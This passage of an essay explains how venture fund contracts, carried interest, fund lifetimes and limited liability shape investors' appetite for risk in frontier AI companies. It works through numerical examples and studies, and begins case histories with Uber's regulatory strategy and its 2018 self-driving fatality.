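# Venture capital payoffs, fund lifetimes and risk-taking in frontier AI companies

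## How venture funds and limited liability shape investors' payoffs

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, expecting most of those companies to disappoint and a few to become very valuable. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents American venture firms, counted $320 billion of venture investment in US companies in 2025, 65.4 percent of it in artificial intelligence (NVCA 2026). Some of that money went to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. If such a company caused a disaster, much of the harm could fall on outsiders, people who don't own the company, work for it or contract with it. Whether its investors have reason to care about that harm depends on how they get paid and what they stand to lose, and both depend on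 fairly old kinds of contract.

### How $100 million moves through a fund

A venture firm sets up a fund, a limited partnership with a fixed life, and acts as its general partner (GP), choosing and managing the investments. Most of the money comes from limited partners (LPs), usually pension funds, endowments, foundations or sovereign wealth funds. LPs have no say in day-to-day decisions and can lose only what they committed.

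Suppose the LPs commit $100 million. The GP calls the money in instalments as it finds companies to back, typically over three to five years, and an LP that misses a call can forfeit the stake it already has. The GP also charges an annual management fee, typically 2 percent of the commitment, or $2 million here. At a flat rate, the fees total $20 million over ten years, which leaves $80 million for companies unless the GP reinvests some early proceeds. Because the fee grows with the size of the fund and not with its results, it gives the GP a reason to raise large funds but no particular reason to gamble with them.

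The fund usually gets preferred stock, a class of share with rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, the right to get the investment back before common shareholders receive anything. NVCA gives the example of an investor who pays $10 million for a fifth of a company, which values the whole at $50 million. If an acquirer later buys the company for $30 million, a fifth of the price would be $6 million, but the preference brings the investor $10 million. At a price of $8 million, the investor takes everything. At $1 billion, the investor does better with a fifth of the proceeds, which is $200 million if no later investor has diluted the stake. The preference therefore helps the investor when the company sells for a modest price, but not when it turns out to be worthless.

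Preferred shareholders typically also get board seats and a veto over major decisions such as new fundraising or a sale of the company. These rights give a fund influence over the company, and a fund's incentives can affect how a company behaves only if it has some such influence.

A venture fund gets cash back when it sells its shares, which is called an exit. Another company may buy the whole business, or the business may list on a stock exchange so that the fund can sell to the public. The fund can also sell its existing shares to another investor in a secondary sale, from which the company receives no money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which many holders may sell at one set price. Acquisitions are far more common than listings (1,396 against 49 in the United States in 2025), but the listings had an exit value of $105.2 billion, nearly as much as the $109.0 billion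 disclosed for acquisitions. Secondary sales came to roughly $106 billion.

The fund then divides the proceeds in a fixed order. The LPs first recover their capital, then receive a preferred return, typically 8 percent a year. After that the GP takes its carried interest, typically 20 percent of the fund's profit. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million of LP money into $300 million, and the GP receives about $40 million while the LPs receive about $260 million. The $40 million is 20 percent of the entire profit, so the GP in this example must catch up to its full share after the LPs receive their preferred return. It would receive less under a contract that paid carried interest only on profit above the 8 percent hurdle. If the fund had returned $60 million instead, the LPs would have lost $40 million. The GP would have earned no carried interest, but it would have kept its fees and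 owed the LPs nothing for the loss.

### Why a wider spread can be worth money

That last asymmetry makes the payoff convex, meaning that it rises more with a good outcome than it falls with an equally bad one. The standard example is a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price.

Suppose an option has a strike price of $100, and the share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 when the option expires. At $110, the holder buys the share for $100 and gains $10. At $90, the holder doesn't buy and gets nothing. The option therefore pays $5 on average. If the share is instead equally likely to be worth $50 or $150, its average value is still $100, so the share's owner gains nothing on average from the wider spread. But the option now pays either nothing or $50, an average of $25, because the holder receives all of the extra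 $40 when the share rises and loses nothing when it falls an extra $40.

Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread, because the average stays the same while extreme outcomes become more likely. *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen, 2007) explains a theorem by the economist Robert Merton, which shows that a wider spread never lowers an option's value but may leave it unchanged. At a strike price of $200, for example, the option would be worthless with either version of the share above. The added risk raises the option's value only if it puts more weight on outcomes above the strike. *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* (Jagannathan, 1984) shows that even Merton's result can fail when investors are not indifferent to risk. An option that pays out mainly when its holders are already rich is worth less to them than its average payoff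 implies.

An investor with an option-like stake benefits from added risk only if it improves the possible payoffs above the strike. A safety shortcut that raises the chance of disaster without raising the chance of a very large success doesn't help that investor. The concern is therefore with risks that also increase the potential upside, such as releasing a product months before a rival does.

### Who holds which option

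People call venture investment option-like for three separate reasons, which they often confuse: the skewed returns of startups, the general partner's carried interest and the shareholder's limited liability. These features apply to different people, and a reform aimed at one may not change the others.

Startup returns are heavily skewed, a pattern investors call power-law returns. According to NVCA, the best one to three investments in a typical successful fund may bring in more than all the rest combined. Everyone who owns shares in a startup is exposed to this skew, including founders, employees, the fund and, through the fund, the LPs. But skew alone does not make a payoff convex. Someone who owned a fifth of a company and was liable for a fifth of its debts would gain and lose in proportion to its value, however skewed the returns. The fund's payoff is convex because the fund can stop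 investing. It invests a first sum, holds back a reserve for later rounds in the companies that do well, and puts no more into the others. If two young companies have the same average prospects, the option to stop is worth more in the one whose future is more uncertain.

Only the GP receives carried interest, which gives it a fifth of the profits and none of the losses. This amounts to a call option on the whole portfolio, with a strike price of roughly the capital that the LPs paid in, plus the 8 percent hurdle where there is one. The LPs have, in effect, sold this option, because they bear the losses on their capital in full and keep only about four-fifths of the gains. If the average result stays the same, a wider spread of results can therefore only shift money from the LPs to the GP. Any conflict here is between two groups of investors who signed a contract with each other. It need not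 hurt anybody else, though the GP's preference for variance may well carry over into the companies it backs.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's unpaid debts or damages. Every shareholder has this protection, from a venture fund to an employee with a few hundred shares, whether or not the company has venture funding. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, the paper behind the standard formula for pricing options, Black and Scholes (1973) pointed out that limited liability makes a share an option too. They imagined a company with bonds that fall due in ten years. On that date the shareholders receive the value of the company's assets minus the debt, or zero, whichever is greater. This is the payoff of a call option on the assets, with the debt as the strike price.

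Legal damages can affect shareholders' payoffs in the same way as bonds. Suppose a company worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm and a court holds it liable for all of it. The shareholders lose their $1 billion, and the victims go without the other $9 billion unless an insurer or a government pays it. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it may cause. The part it cannot pay does not deter it. The best evidence on how far real companies act on this comes from polluters and oil drillers.

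Unlike victims, bondholders choose to take on the company's risk by lending to it. Black and Scholes work out the discount bondholders should demand for the risk of default, and describe the clauses that protect them, such as limits on dividends and a ban on new debt of equal or higher rank. A person harmed by a company they never dealt with gets neither. However, limited liability only matters once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, so the shareholders of a very valuable company would pay for most ordinary accidents in full, provided that courts hold the company liable.

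### The ten-year clock

Haste comes from the fund term more than from any of these three options. The term is the fund's contractual life, usually ten years with one or two short extensions. By the end, the GP is supposed to have sold everything and returned the money.

The preferred return adds to the pressure because the longer a fund takes to sell its investments, the more the LPs must receive before the GP earns any carried interest. If the LPs paid in their $100 million at the start and their 8 percent return compounds, that threshold is about $147 million for a sale after five years and about $216 million for a sale after ten.

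A GP's incentives also depend on the next fund, which it usually tries to raise within three to five years, long before the current one has finished. A fund's value typically falls during its first four years or so, as fees and early failures come out of it, and the winners only start to show later. The GP therefore has to ask for new money when it has returned little cash, and a steep rise in a company's valuation or an early sale can substitute for final results. Chung, Sensoy and colleagues studied pay in private equity, the wider industry that includes venture capital. They found that what a GP can expect to gain from future fundraising by doing well today is of the same order of magnitude as the reward from carried interest, though the effect is weaker for venture funds than for funds that buy established companies. The need to raise another fund rewards success that comes early enough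 to show investors, but it also gives the GP something to lose, since a firm whose last fund was ruined may never raise another.

A fund's deadline is less strict than its contract suggests. The median company that listed in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture financing. At that pace, a company that took its first money at the end of a fund's third year would list in the fund's eleventh year, past the normal term. NVCA reports that extensions, once exceptional, have become routine, and quotes an LP, Adam Grosher of the J. Paul Getty Trust, on funds that are "15, 18, even 20 years old" and still hold companies he would be happy to keep. GPs can move a company out of an ageing fund into a new vehicle, letting each LP choose between cash and a continued stake. A fund can also cash out through a secondary sale without any change in the company's plans.

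### The charge, in three claims

Applied to frontier AI developers, the case against this way of financing companies amounts to three claims.

One view is that this payoff structure rewards variance. Investors who keep the gains above some threshold but don't bear the losses below it would then prefer a developer that gambles to one that reaches the same average result steadily, and would use their money and board seats to encourage risk-taking.

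Venture funding may also reward speed. Limited fund lifetimes, hurdle rates that compound and the need to impress investors in the next fund would all favour a developer that releases products and raises its valuation soon, even where waiting would make the technology safer or the company more valuable in the end.

The most serious claim about venture funding is that it leaves outsiders to bear tail losses. A tail loss is a rare loss far larger than ordinary ones, often more than the company that causes it is worth. Under limited liability, the excess falls on people other than the owners. Limited partners (LPs) can offset the failure of any one company by holding many, which makes that risk diversifiable, but they cannot do the same with a catastrophe that damages the whole economy. Pension funds, for example, had on average only 13.7 percent of their assets in private equity of all kinds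 in 2024, so such an event would hit them through nearly everything else they own. LPs therefore have an interest in avoiding such a catastrophe, but they have no role in the fund's decisions.

Each claim can be true without the others. A fund near the end of its term may push a steady company into an early sale without making it take risks. A wealthy family with no deadline can back one risky project after another and pay for every failure itself. A cautious, century-old chemical company with no venture investors may still cause a spill it cannot afford to clean up.

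The distinction between fund incentives and limited liability matters in AI because much of the money does not come from venture funds. Corporations, sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and other non-traditional investors took part in deals that made up 83 percent of US venture investment by value in 2025. A chip maker that buys shares in an AI developer with its own cash has no ten-year term to meet and pays no general partner a share of the profit. The arguments from carried interest and fund terms therefore do not apply to it, but limited liability still protects it.

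## One fund investor's record: a few companies earn most of the return

Horsley Bridge is a limited partner that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. It gave anonymous data on the returns from those funds' investments to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm it backs. Dixon (2015) published the figures in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*. About 6 percent of the investments, which received 4.5 percent of the money, produced about 60 percent of the total returns. *In praise of failure*, by Dixon's colleague Evans, reports that the sample covered just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014, and that around half of them returned less than they cost.

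If "returns" means the money that came back, each dollar invested in the successful 6 percent brought back about 32 times as much as each dollar invested in the rest. The other 94 percent would then have lost money as a group unless the funds overall returned more than about 2.4 times what they invested.

Dixon also sorted the funds by their results. Bad funds had many losing investments and good funds had fewer, but great funds had more than good ones. The great funds did better because their successes were larger. According to Evans, investments that made more than 10x averaged 26.7x in funds that returned 3x to 5x, and 64.3x in funds that returned more than 5x. Dixon compares the great funds to Babe Ruth, the baseball player who hit many home runs but also struck out often.

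Dixon's figures don't establish that taking bigger risks makes a fund better, because he ranked the funds after their results were known. Funds that took big risks and failed are presumably among the bad funds, which also lost often. The best funds may also have bought earlier in companies' lives, when failure is more common and shares are cheaper.

Figures from another investor, Correlation Ventures, show a similar skew. Levine (2020) reports in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* that 65 percent of the investment rounds in those figures failed to return the money invested, and only 4 percent returned more than ten times that amount. These results are worse than Horsley Bridge's, perhaps because Horsley Bridge picks the funds it backs.

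### How much the largest successes are worth

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, turned records like these into a formula. They work at Moonfire Ventures, a firm that makes very early investments, and wanted to know how many companies a fund should hold. They judged that a power law was a good fit to the Correlation and Horsley Bridge figures, to data from the investment platform AngelList and to their own records. In their fit no investment returns less than 0.35 times its cost, and the share of investments that return more than *x* times their cost is

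(0.35 / *x*)^1.05

When *x* is 1, this is 33 percent, so 67 percent of investments lose money. When *x* is 10, it is 3 percent. Both results are close to Correlation's.

Farina and colleagues give the exponent as 2.05 because they write the law as a density, which describes how likely returns are near a given value. The exponent for the share above a value is one lower, 1.05. The fitted law therefore has an average return of 0.35 × 1.05 / 0.05, or 7.35x. Using 2.05 in the expression above by mistake would give an average of 0.68x, a loss.

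That average assumes that returns have no upper limit. If we instead count every return above some ceiling *M* as exactly *M*, as Farina and colleagues do, the average falls to 7.35 − 6.64 / *M*^0.05.

| Ceiling on returns | Chance that an investment reaches it | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 50x | 1 in 183 | 1.9x |
| 1,000x | 1 in 4,250 | 2.6x |
| 20,000x | 1 in 99,000 | 3.3x |
| None | – | 7.4x |

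The choice of convention changes these numbers a little. Excluding the investments above the ceiling, instead of counting them at the ceiling, would lower the first two averages to 1.6x and 2.4x. Farina and colleagues also stretch the losing returns downwards until the worst reach zero, since most failed investments return nothing or close to it. This lowers every average in the table by about 0.16x.

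The bottom row isn't a credible forecast. The largest return that Farina and colleagues mention is roughly 20,000x, on the first angel investment in Google, and more than half of the 7.4x comes from the part of returns above that level. The 1,000x row looks much more like the historical record. With that ceiling and the stretched losses, investments that return more than 10x bring in about 61 percent of all the money, close to Horsley Bridge's 60 percent, though the formula has fewer such investments.

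Raising the ceiling from 50x to 1,000x adds about 0.76x to the average, although fewer than one investment in 180 returns more than 50x. Rescuing every failing company in the portfolio, so that each returned exactly what it had cost, would add only 0.29x, or 0.45x with the stretched losses. On these numbers, an investor gains more by making sure that nothing holds back the rare company that might return 1,000x than by preventing all the failures. Evans similarly advises founders and investors to ask of an idea, "what would it be if it worked?"

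The effect is stronger for investors who are good at picking companies. Farina and colleagues represent such an investor with a density exponent of 1.85, which makes large successes more common. The higher ceiling raises this investor's average from 2.9x to 5.7x, but raises the average of an investor who picks poorly, with an exponent of 2.5, only from 0.99x to 1.04x.

Few funds will earn these averages. Levine estimates that a typical fund makes 25 to 40 investments. Under the fitted law, a fund with 30 investments has a 41 percent chance of holding no company that returns more than 10x, and a 15 percent chance of holding at least one that returns 50x or more.

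In frontier AI, the priorities that follow from a power law are mainly those of early investors. Farina and colleagues used data on early investments, and they warn that later ones carry less risk and less upside. Someone who buys into a developer valued at $500 billion would make 50 times their money only if it came to be worth $25 trillion.

### A worse bet that pays the manager more

Besides this skew, carried interest gives the general partner a separate preference, and a simple example shows how strong it can be.

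A GP runs a $100 million fund and can manage its companies in two ways. The steady way brings in $120 million for certain. The gamble has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $1 billion, and otherwise brings in $20 million. Carried interest is 20 percent of the profit, with no hurdle.

| Expected amount | Steady | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Total proceeds | $120 million | $118 million |
| GP's carried interest | $4 million | $18 million |
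| LPs' share | $116 million | $100 million |

If the gamble succeeds, the GP earns $180 million, a fifth of the $900 million profit. If it fails, the GP earns no carried interest. On average, the LPs would just get back the $100 million they put in. Compared with the steady course, the gamble loses $2 million of value and moves another $14 million from the LPs to the GP.

A GP who looked only at expected carried interest would still favor much worse gambles. The gamble would raise the GP's expected carry whenever the chance of the billion exceeded 2.2 percent, though at 2.2 percent the fund would bring in only $42 million on average. LPs who were indifferent to risk would want a chance of at least 12 percent.

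In this example, a preferred return for the LPs encourages the GP to take risks. If the LPs must first receive 8 percent a year, compounded, a $120 million sale pays the GP nothing unless it happens within about two and a half years, while a $1 billion sale easily clears the hurdle even after ten years.

*Why are buyouts levered*, a theoretical paper on private equity, describes a related conflict that begins when GPs raise money. Because GPs bear less of the downside in any deal, they have an incentive to overstate how good their potential investments are. LPs then have to guard against GPs presenting bad companies as good ones, as well as gambling with good companies.

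Buchner and Wagner (2017), in *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?*, built a full model of a private equity fund's cash flows and fees to test whether this kind of pay rewards excessive risk. It did when they counted only the manager's income from the current fund, but the answer changed when they included the manager's prospect of raising another fund.

### What holds managers back

Carried interest is the smaller part of a GP's expected income. Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, used the records of a large investor in 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006 to estimate what each contract would pay the managers. About two-thirds of the expected revenue came from fixed components that did not depend on performance. Buchner and Wagner (2014), in an earlier presentation of their model in *Alternative Investment Vehicles*, calculated an even larger fixed share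 for a typical buyout fund, which buys established companies. For every $100 that investors committed, the management fee was worth $15.86 and the carried interest between $3.45 and $3.88.

This alone doesn't answer the objection to carried interest, because a fixed fee is the same whichever course the GP chooses and so can't offset the extra $14 million of expected carried interest from the gamble. Fees matter because the GP could lose the fee on its next fund.

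In Buchner and Wagner's model, a GP can raise another fund only if the current one earns a minimum return. The following figures apply that rule to the $100 million fund, using their value for the fees and their 5 percent discount rate, and assuming a ten-year wait for the carried interest. If the LPs require only their money back, the steady course lets the GP raise one fund after another, and the GP's lifetime income is worth about $47 million. The gamble is worth only about $29 million, despite its larger carried interest, because it usually ends the GP's career.

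But $120 million after ten years is a return of only 1.8 percent a year. If the LPs insist on more than that, the steady course is certain to end the GP's career and is worth about $18 million. The gamble is then the better choice, because it is still worth $29 million.

The need to raise another fund therefore makes GPs careful only if careful management is enough to satisfy LPs. Buchner and Wagner found that skilled managers have a reason to reduce risk, because they can expect to satisfy LPs without taking big risks, whereas managers with little skill have the most to gain from a risky bet. Chung and colleagues estimate that future funds matter about as much to a GP as carried interest does, so the incentive is strong, but whether it encourages or discourages risk depends on who manages the fund and what LPs expect.

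GPs may also dislike risk simply because they don't want to lose money. One company's failure hardly affects a widely diversified LP, but a GP's pay and reputation depend on a couple of dozen companies. *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that this affects the prices at which GPs invest. The GP agrees its pay with the LPs before it has found any companies. If it then finds an unusually risky one, it can't ask the LPs for more, so it demands cheaper shares from the founder. The LPs also benefit from the lower price, even though they didn't need compensation for a risk they could average out.

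The theory predicts that funds with more company-specific risk should earn more for their LPs, and Ewens and colleagues tested this on 1,040 venture funds raised between 1980 and 2007. They measured how far each fund's quarterly returns strayed from what stock market movements would explain, then sorted the funds into four equal groups by that measure. After fees, the riskiest group earned 2.55 percent a quarter more than its market exposure would predict, while the least risky group earned 1.6 percent less. The pattern held when they controlled for the funds' size, age and stage of investment, and for how often the GPs updated their valuations.

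Ewens and colleagues explain those two percentages with a model in which GPs are reluctant to take risks and pass up some worthwhile companies for being too uncertain. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude nearly the opposite, that gambling pays. I wouldn't favor either reading based on this result alone, since skewed returns can produce the same pattern. A fund that happens to own one 60x company will show both a high return and a large departure from the market, whatever its manager thought of risk beforehand.

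Their paper also argues more directly against the idea that carried interest always encourages gambling. Carried interest works like an option, so a wider spread of returns makes it more valuable, but a GP who dislikes risk also loses from that spread. Which effect is stronger depends on how the fund is doing compared with the point at which carried interest begins. If that point is well below the return the GP expects, the two effects can cancel out, and the GP then has no wish to change the risk. If it is at or above the expected return, the GP prefers more risk.

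If the companies in the $100 million fund are already worth $1 billion, selling now would earn the GP $180 million. Holding on, with an even chance of ending at $500 million or $1.5 billion, would earn the GP either $80 million or $280 million, which averages the same $180 million. The GP gains nothing on average from taking the risk and, if at all cautious, would sell. If the companies are worth only $50 million, selling earns no carried interest, but a one-in-ten chance of reaching $500 million is worth $8 million to the GP on average, even if the companies otherwise end up worthless. The temptation to gamble is therefore greatest in a struggling fund. A fund that bought into Anthropic years before its 2026 listing resembles the first case.

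If GPs cared only about expected value, making them invest their own money would do little in the original example, where the GP would have to put up $87.5 million of the $100 million before the steady course became the better choice. It works better on people who fear losses. Bienz, Thorburn and Walz (2023), in *Fund ownership, wealth, and risk-taking*, studied Norwegian private equity managers and found that those with more of their own wealth in the fund bought companies with steadier cash flows. They also loaded the companies with more debt, which adds back some of the risk.

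### From a spread in value to danger for outsiders

So far, this concerns only the fund. A fund can reduce the risk from ordinary business failure by investing in many companies. Farina and colleagues simulated 100,000 funds with 300 companies each. Most of the companies lost money, but no fund returned less than 0.8 times what it invested.

Spreading money in this way can lead to bolder investments. *Diversification, Risk, and Returns in Venture Capital*, a 2017 study by Buchner and others, covers 308 venture funds and 10,131 companies. As summarised in Johnston's *Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022), they argue that cautious managers can back riskier companies when they spread their money across industries and stages. They also found higher returns in the more diversified funds, except among inexperienced managers. This willingness to back riskier companies is one of the main benefits of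 venture capital when a technology can fail without hurting anyone else.

Farina and colleagues' simulation works because it draws each company's return independently, but a catastrophe would bring down many companies at once. A pension fund with $100 billion might have $100 million of it in a venture fund. If the venture fund loses everything, the pension fund loses 0.1 percent of its assets. If an AI disaster cuts the value of everything else it owns by a tenth, it loses about $10 billion. A risky strategy at one developer that raised the pension fund's expected proceeds by $50 million would therefore be a bad bet for the pension fund if it added more than half a percentage point to the chance of such a disaster. The GP's carried interest depends only on the venture fund's profit, so the contract gives the GP no reason to consider the $10 billion loss.

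The pension fund also can't protect itself by refusing to invest. The disaster would hit its other holdings whether or not it owned shares in the developer responsible, and by staying out it would give up the gains. An LP could do some good by using its influence with GPs, but it would have to make the effort itself while every other investor shared the benefit. Even then, it would be acting to protect its portfolio, which doesn't adequately reflect the harm to the lives and property of people who own no shares.

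The Horsley Bridge record is good evidence that venture investors tolerate failure in exchange for rare successes. It doesn't show how often or how badly their gambles harm other people, because data on fund returns show a return of zero both for a startup that closes quietly and for one that ruins its neighbours.

A wide spread in a company's possible value may also have nothing to do with danger to outsiders. If a developer spent billions on a new training method that failed, its shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss. Another developer might save a little money by neglecting the security of a routine, profitable product, which would hardly change the spread of the company's value but could hurt many people. To show that venture funds' incentives endanger outsiders, one has to show that the same decision increases both the chance of a huge success and the chance of serious harm.

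In a hypothetical case, releasing a model early raises the chance of its developer becoming worth $1 trillion from 10 to 11 percent, which adds $10 billion to the company's expected value. That alone would be ordinary competition, but the early release also adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $20 billion. Because of limited liability, such a small chance of an accident barely affects the shareholders' calculation, so they favour the release.

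Even then, the company has to choose what the fund prefers. As Evans points out, founders normally run only one company at a time and commit years of their lives to it. A founder who could sell for a certain fortune therefore has good reason to turn down a gamble that looks attractive to a fund with thirty companies. Investors who want the gamble must either find founders who also want it or give founders a reason to go along. The histories of Uber, WeWork and FTX offer ways to test this.

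## Uber, WeWork and FTX: venture investors and founders' risks

A founder who has everything invested in one company may refuse a gamble that suits a fund invested in thirty. Older venture capital theory focused on the opposite problem, in which founders gamble with or waste investors' money while the investors try to monitor them. Sahlman (1990) developed this account in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*, and Gilson (2003) brought it to legal scholars in *Engineering a Venture Capital Market*.

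On this view, investors know less than the founder about the product and the founder's abilities, and once they have invested, they cannot easily tell whether the founder is building the company or spending the money for personal benefit. They respond by paying founders mostly in shares and by providing the money in stages, usually enough for one or two years at a time. By the next stage, the founder may have a working prototype instead of a forecast, and if not, the investors can decline to invest more. They also help run the company. Gilson notes that venture investors could commonly name a majority of the directors even when they held a minority of the votes.

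Sahlman and Gilson saw that these contracts make the founder's shares resemble an option, because the founder receives nothing until the investors have recovered their money. They feared this would tempt founders to take excessive risks, and counted on the investors' close involvement to prevent it. If they were right, having a venture fund on the board makes a company more careful, at least with money.

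### Paying a founder to take risks

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that, contrary to this "monitor model", investors want companies to take more risk than founders do. Investors want companies to gamble because one or two huge successes decide a fund's results, but cautious founders resist. To win a founder's consent, investors let her sell some shares early if the company grows, let her keep her job if it struggles, and arrange a soft landing if it fails, such as a sale to a company that will employ her. Investors can't easily write these promises into a contract, so they need a "founder-friendly" reputation to make them believable.

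A worked example shows how the bargain could work. A startup needs $20 million, half of it now and half in a second round. The founder has no other wealth. After the first round she chooses between a steady plan and a risky one, and the contract cannot specify which. Before the second round, news arrives that is equally likely to be good or bad, and an investor with enough control can then replace her. A second piece of news, also equally likely to be good or bad, determines the company's sale price.

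| News (each row has a 25% chance) | Sale price, steady plan | Sale price, risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, then bad | $12 million | $0 |
| Bad, then good | $25 million | $50 million |
| Good, then bad | $20 million | $0 |
| Good, then good | $75 million | $150 million |
| Average | $33 million | $50 million |

The risky plan is worth $17 million more on average. But an extra dollar matters less to the founder the richer she becomes, which Broughman and Wansley represent by scoring each payout at its square root. If the investors hold common stock like hers, she narrowly prefers the steady plan, which scores 4.35 against 4.22. (The first investor's stake lowers both scores in the same proportion.)

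The founder's choice reverses because the investors in the example hold participating preferred stock, which lets them take back their $20 million first and then also share in whatever is left. A sale at $12 million or $20 million now brings her nothing, so the steady plan no longer protects her from a bad outcome. Its score falls to 2.41, while the risky plan scores 3.86.

The founder's claim has become convex, like a call option, because it pays nothing until the sale price passes $20 million and then rises with the price. The investors' claim is concave, because they collect every dollar up to $20 million and only a fraction of each dollar above that. A wider spread of prices around $20 million would therefore raise the founder's average payoff and lower the investors'.

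The incentives are less consistent with convertible preferred stock, whose holders must choose between their money back and their share of the sale. For the investor in NVCA's example, who paid $10 million for a fifth of a company, the payoff is concave around a sale price of $10 million but convex around $50 million, where the fifth becomes worth more than the refund. A certain sale at $50 million would leave $40 million for the founder and the other common shareholders. An even chance of $10 million or $90 million would bring them either nothing or $72 million, an average of $36 million, so the founder loses from the gamble and the investor gains. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge this exception but think it matters little in practice, since both kinds of preferred stock pay founders best after a huge success. However, the participating kind, which rewards founders' risk-taking more consistently,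 has become less common since 2008, which is awkward for their argument.

Preferred stock also leaves the founder with more risk than before, so she may turn down the deal. Suppose she can choose between two investors. One, the monitor, will replace her after bad early news. Replacing her raises the company's value by 10 percent in those cases, so the monitor can pay a little more for its shares. The other, the founder-friendly investor, will leave her in charge, which is worth $2 million to her. The cost of risk in the table is the amount she would give up to swap an uncertain payout for a certain one.

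| Offer ($ million) | Expected payout | Cost of risk | Value of staying in charge | Worth to founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 31.25 | 17.54 | 1.00 | 14.71 |
| Founder-friendly | 30.00 | 17.25 | 2.00 | 14.75 |
| Founder-friendly, with early sale | 30.00 | 14.80 | 2.00 | 17.20 |

Broughman and Wansley chose their numbers to make the first two offers nearly equal, so the early sale decides the founder's choice. After good early news, the investor buys $2 million of her shares at a fair price, which costs the investor nothing on average. If the company then collapses, the founder has $2 million instead of nothing, and she values that protection at about $2.5 million. Much of that value comes from the assumption that she has no savings. If she had $1 million in the bank, the same sale would be worth about $1.3 million to her.

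In this example, the investors persuade a cautious founder to take a worthwhile risk, because Broughman and Wansley assume that the risky plan has the higher average value. If every price in the risky plan fell by the same proportion, a founder facing preferred stock would return to the steady plan once the risky plan's average dropped below about $32 million, just under the steady plan's $33 million. The effects of her caution and her option-like shares almost cancel out, so she chooses roughly what is best for the shareholders as a group. Broughman and Wansley also warn that society bears some of the risk. That warning doesn't follow from their model, which includes no outsiders, and it depends on whether the plans that investors favor are also dangerous to other people.

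### Founders have gained control

The figures Broughman and Wansley collect show that investors give up much of the power the monitor model relies on. Series A is usually a startup's first major round of venture investment.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Boards under investor control after Series A | 37.3% (2002) | 10.1% (2017) |
| Average stake sold in Series A | 46% (2002) | 30% (2019) |
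| Founders replaced as chief executive | 40% within 40 months (mid-1990s study) | About 15% within four years (first funded 2004–2014) |
| Venture-backed listings with extra votes for some shares | Below 10% (1990s and 2000s) | Around 30% (recent years) |

The figures on founder replacement come from different samples, so the size of that fall is uncertain. But the trends are all in the same direction, and some investors advertise the change. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, has announced that it does not remove founders.

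Competition among investors may explain this, even if they had no wish for founders to gamble. As more money came into venture capital, investors had to court the best founders, and supervision was easy to give up. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, has said that investors neglect governance for fear of "losing the next big one." The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda ask why investors don't keep their powers and offer a higher price instead. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder with more shares and therefore more risk, while selling some shares early reduces her risk. Another possible explanation is that cheap cloud computing let investors make many small bets and put off close supervision until they saw which companies were doing well.

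These explanations are hard to tell apart. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of early rounds included some sale of founders' shares. Such sales would be common if investors were rewarding risk, but also if they were merely competing to please founders.

Two Delaware lawsuits give more direct evidence of what investors wanted. Good Technology, a mobile security company, turned down an $825 million offer in March 2015 while preparing to go public. Its results then disappointed and its cash ran low, but a director from one of its venture investors refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The company sold that September for $425 million, of which common shareholders received $40 million. They sued, and the case settled for $52 million. Before the settlement, the judge found evidence that the directors' own interests made them too willing to take risks. The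 investors in Trados, a profitable translation-software company with little prospect of becoming huge, wanted to get out and arranged a $60 million sale that paid common shareholders nothing.

A fund that depends on rare successes has reason to hold out in the first case and leave in the second. In both, the people who lost out were mainly employees and other shareholders, who had at least chosen to deal with the company.

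### Uber: defying regulators and testing cars

Investors' public advice to founders is also evidence, though Broughman and Wansley concede that they can't observe private advice. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, coined the term "blitzscaling" for growing very fast and accepting waste and mistakes. He advises founders to vet new employees less carefully, release products that embarrass them and "let fires burn" when a problem doesn't threaten the company's immediate survival. For example, PayPal, where he was an executive, covered the cost of card fraud until it could find a way to prevent it. But Hoffman says a first product shouldn't leave a founder "ashamed or indicted."

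Uber went further and built a business that depended on changing the law, a strategy the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship. It defied local taxi rules, attracted passengers with fares below cost and called on them for support when officials tried to stop it. Many governments gave way. This was a gamble, because a court or regulator could have ended the business, as the US Supreme Court effectively did to Aereo, a television startup, in 2014. Uber was worth about $76 billion at the end of its first day of trading in 2019, and Benchmark made $5.8 billion.

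Taxi companies bore part of the cost of this strategy, while passengers got cheap rides. People disagree about whether the public gained overall. Uber's self-driving cars posed a more serious danger to outsiders.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed the system not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a collision, even if braking would make the collision less severe. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. It relied on the operator in the driver's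 seat to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

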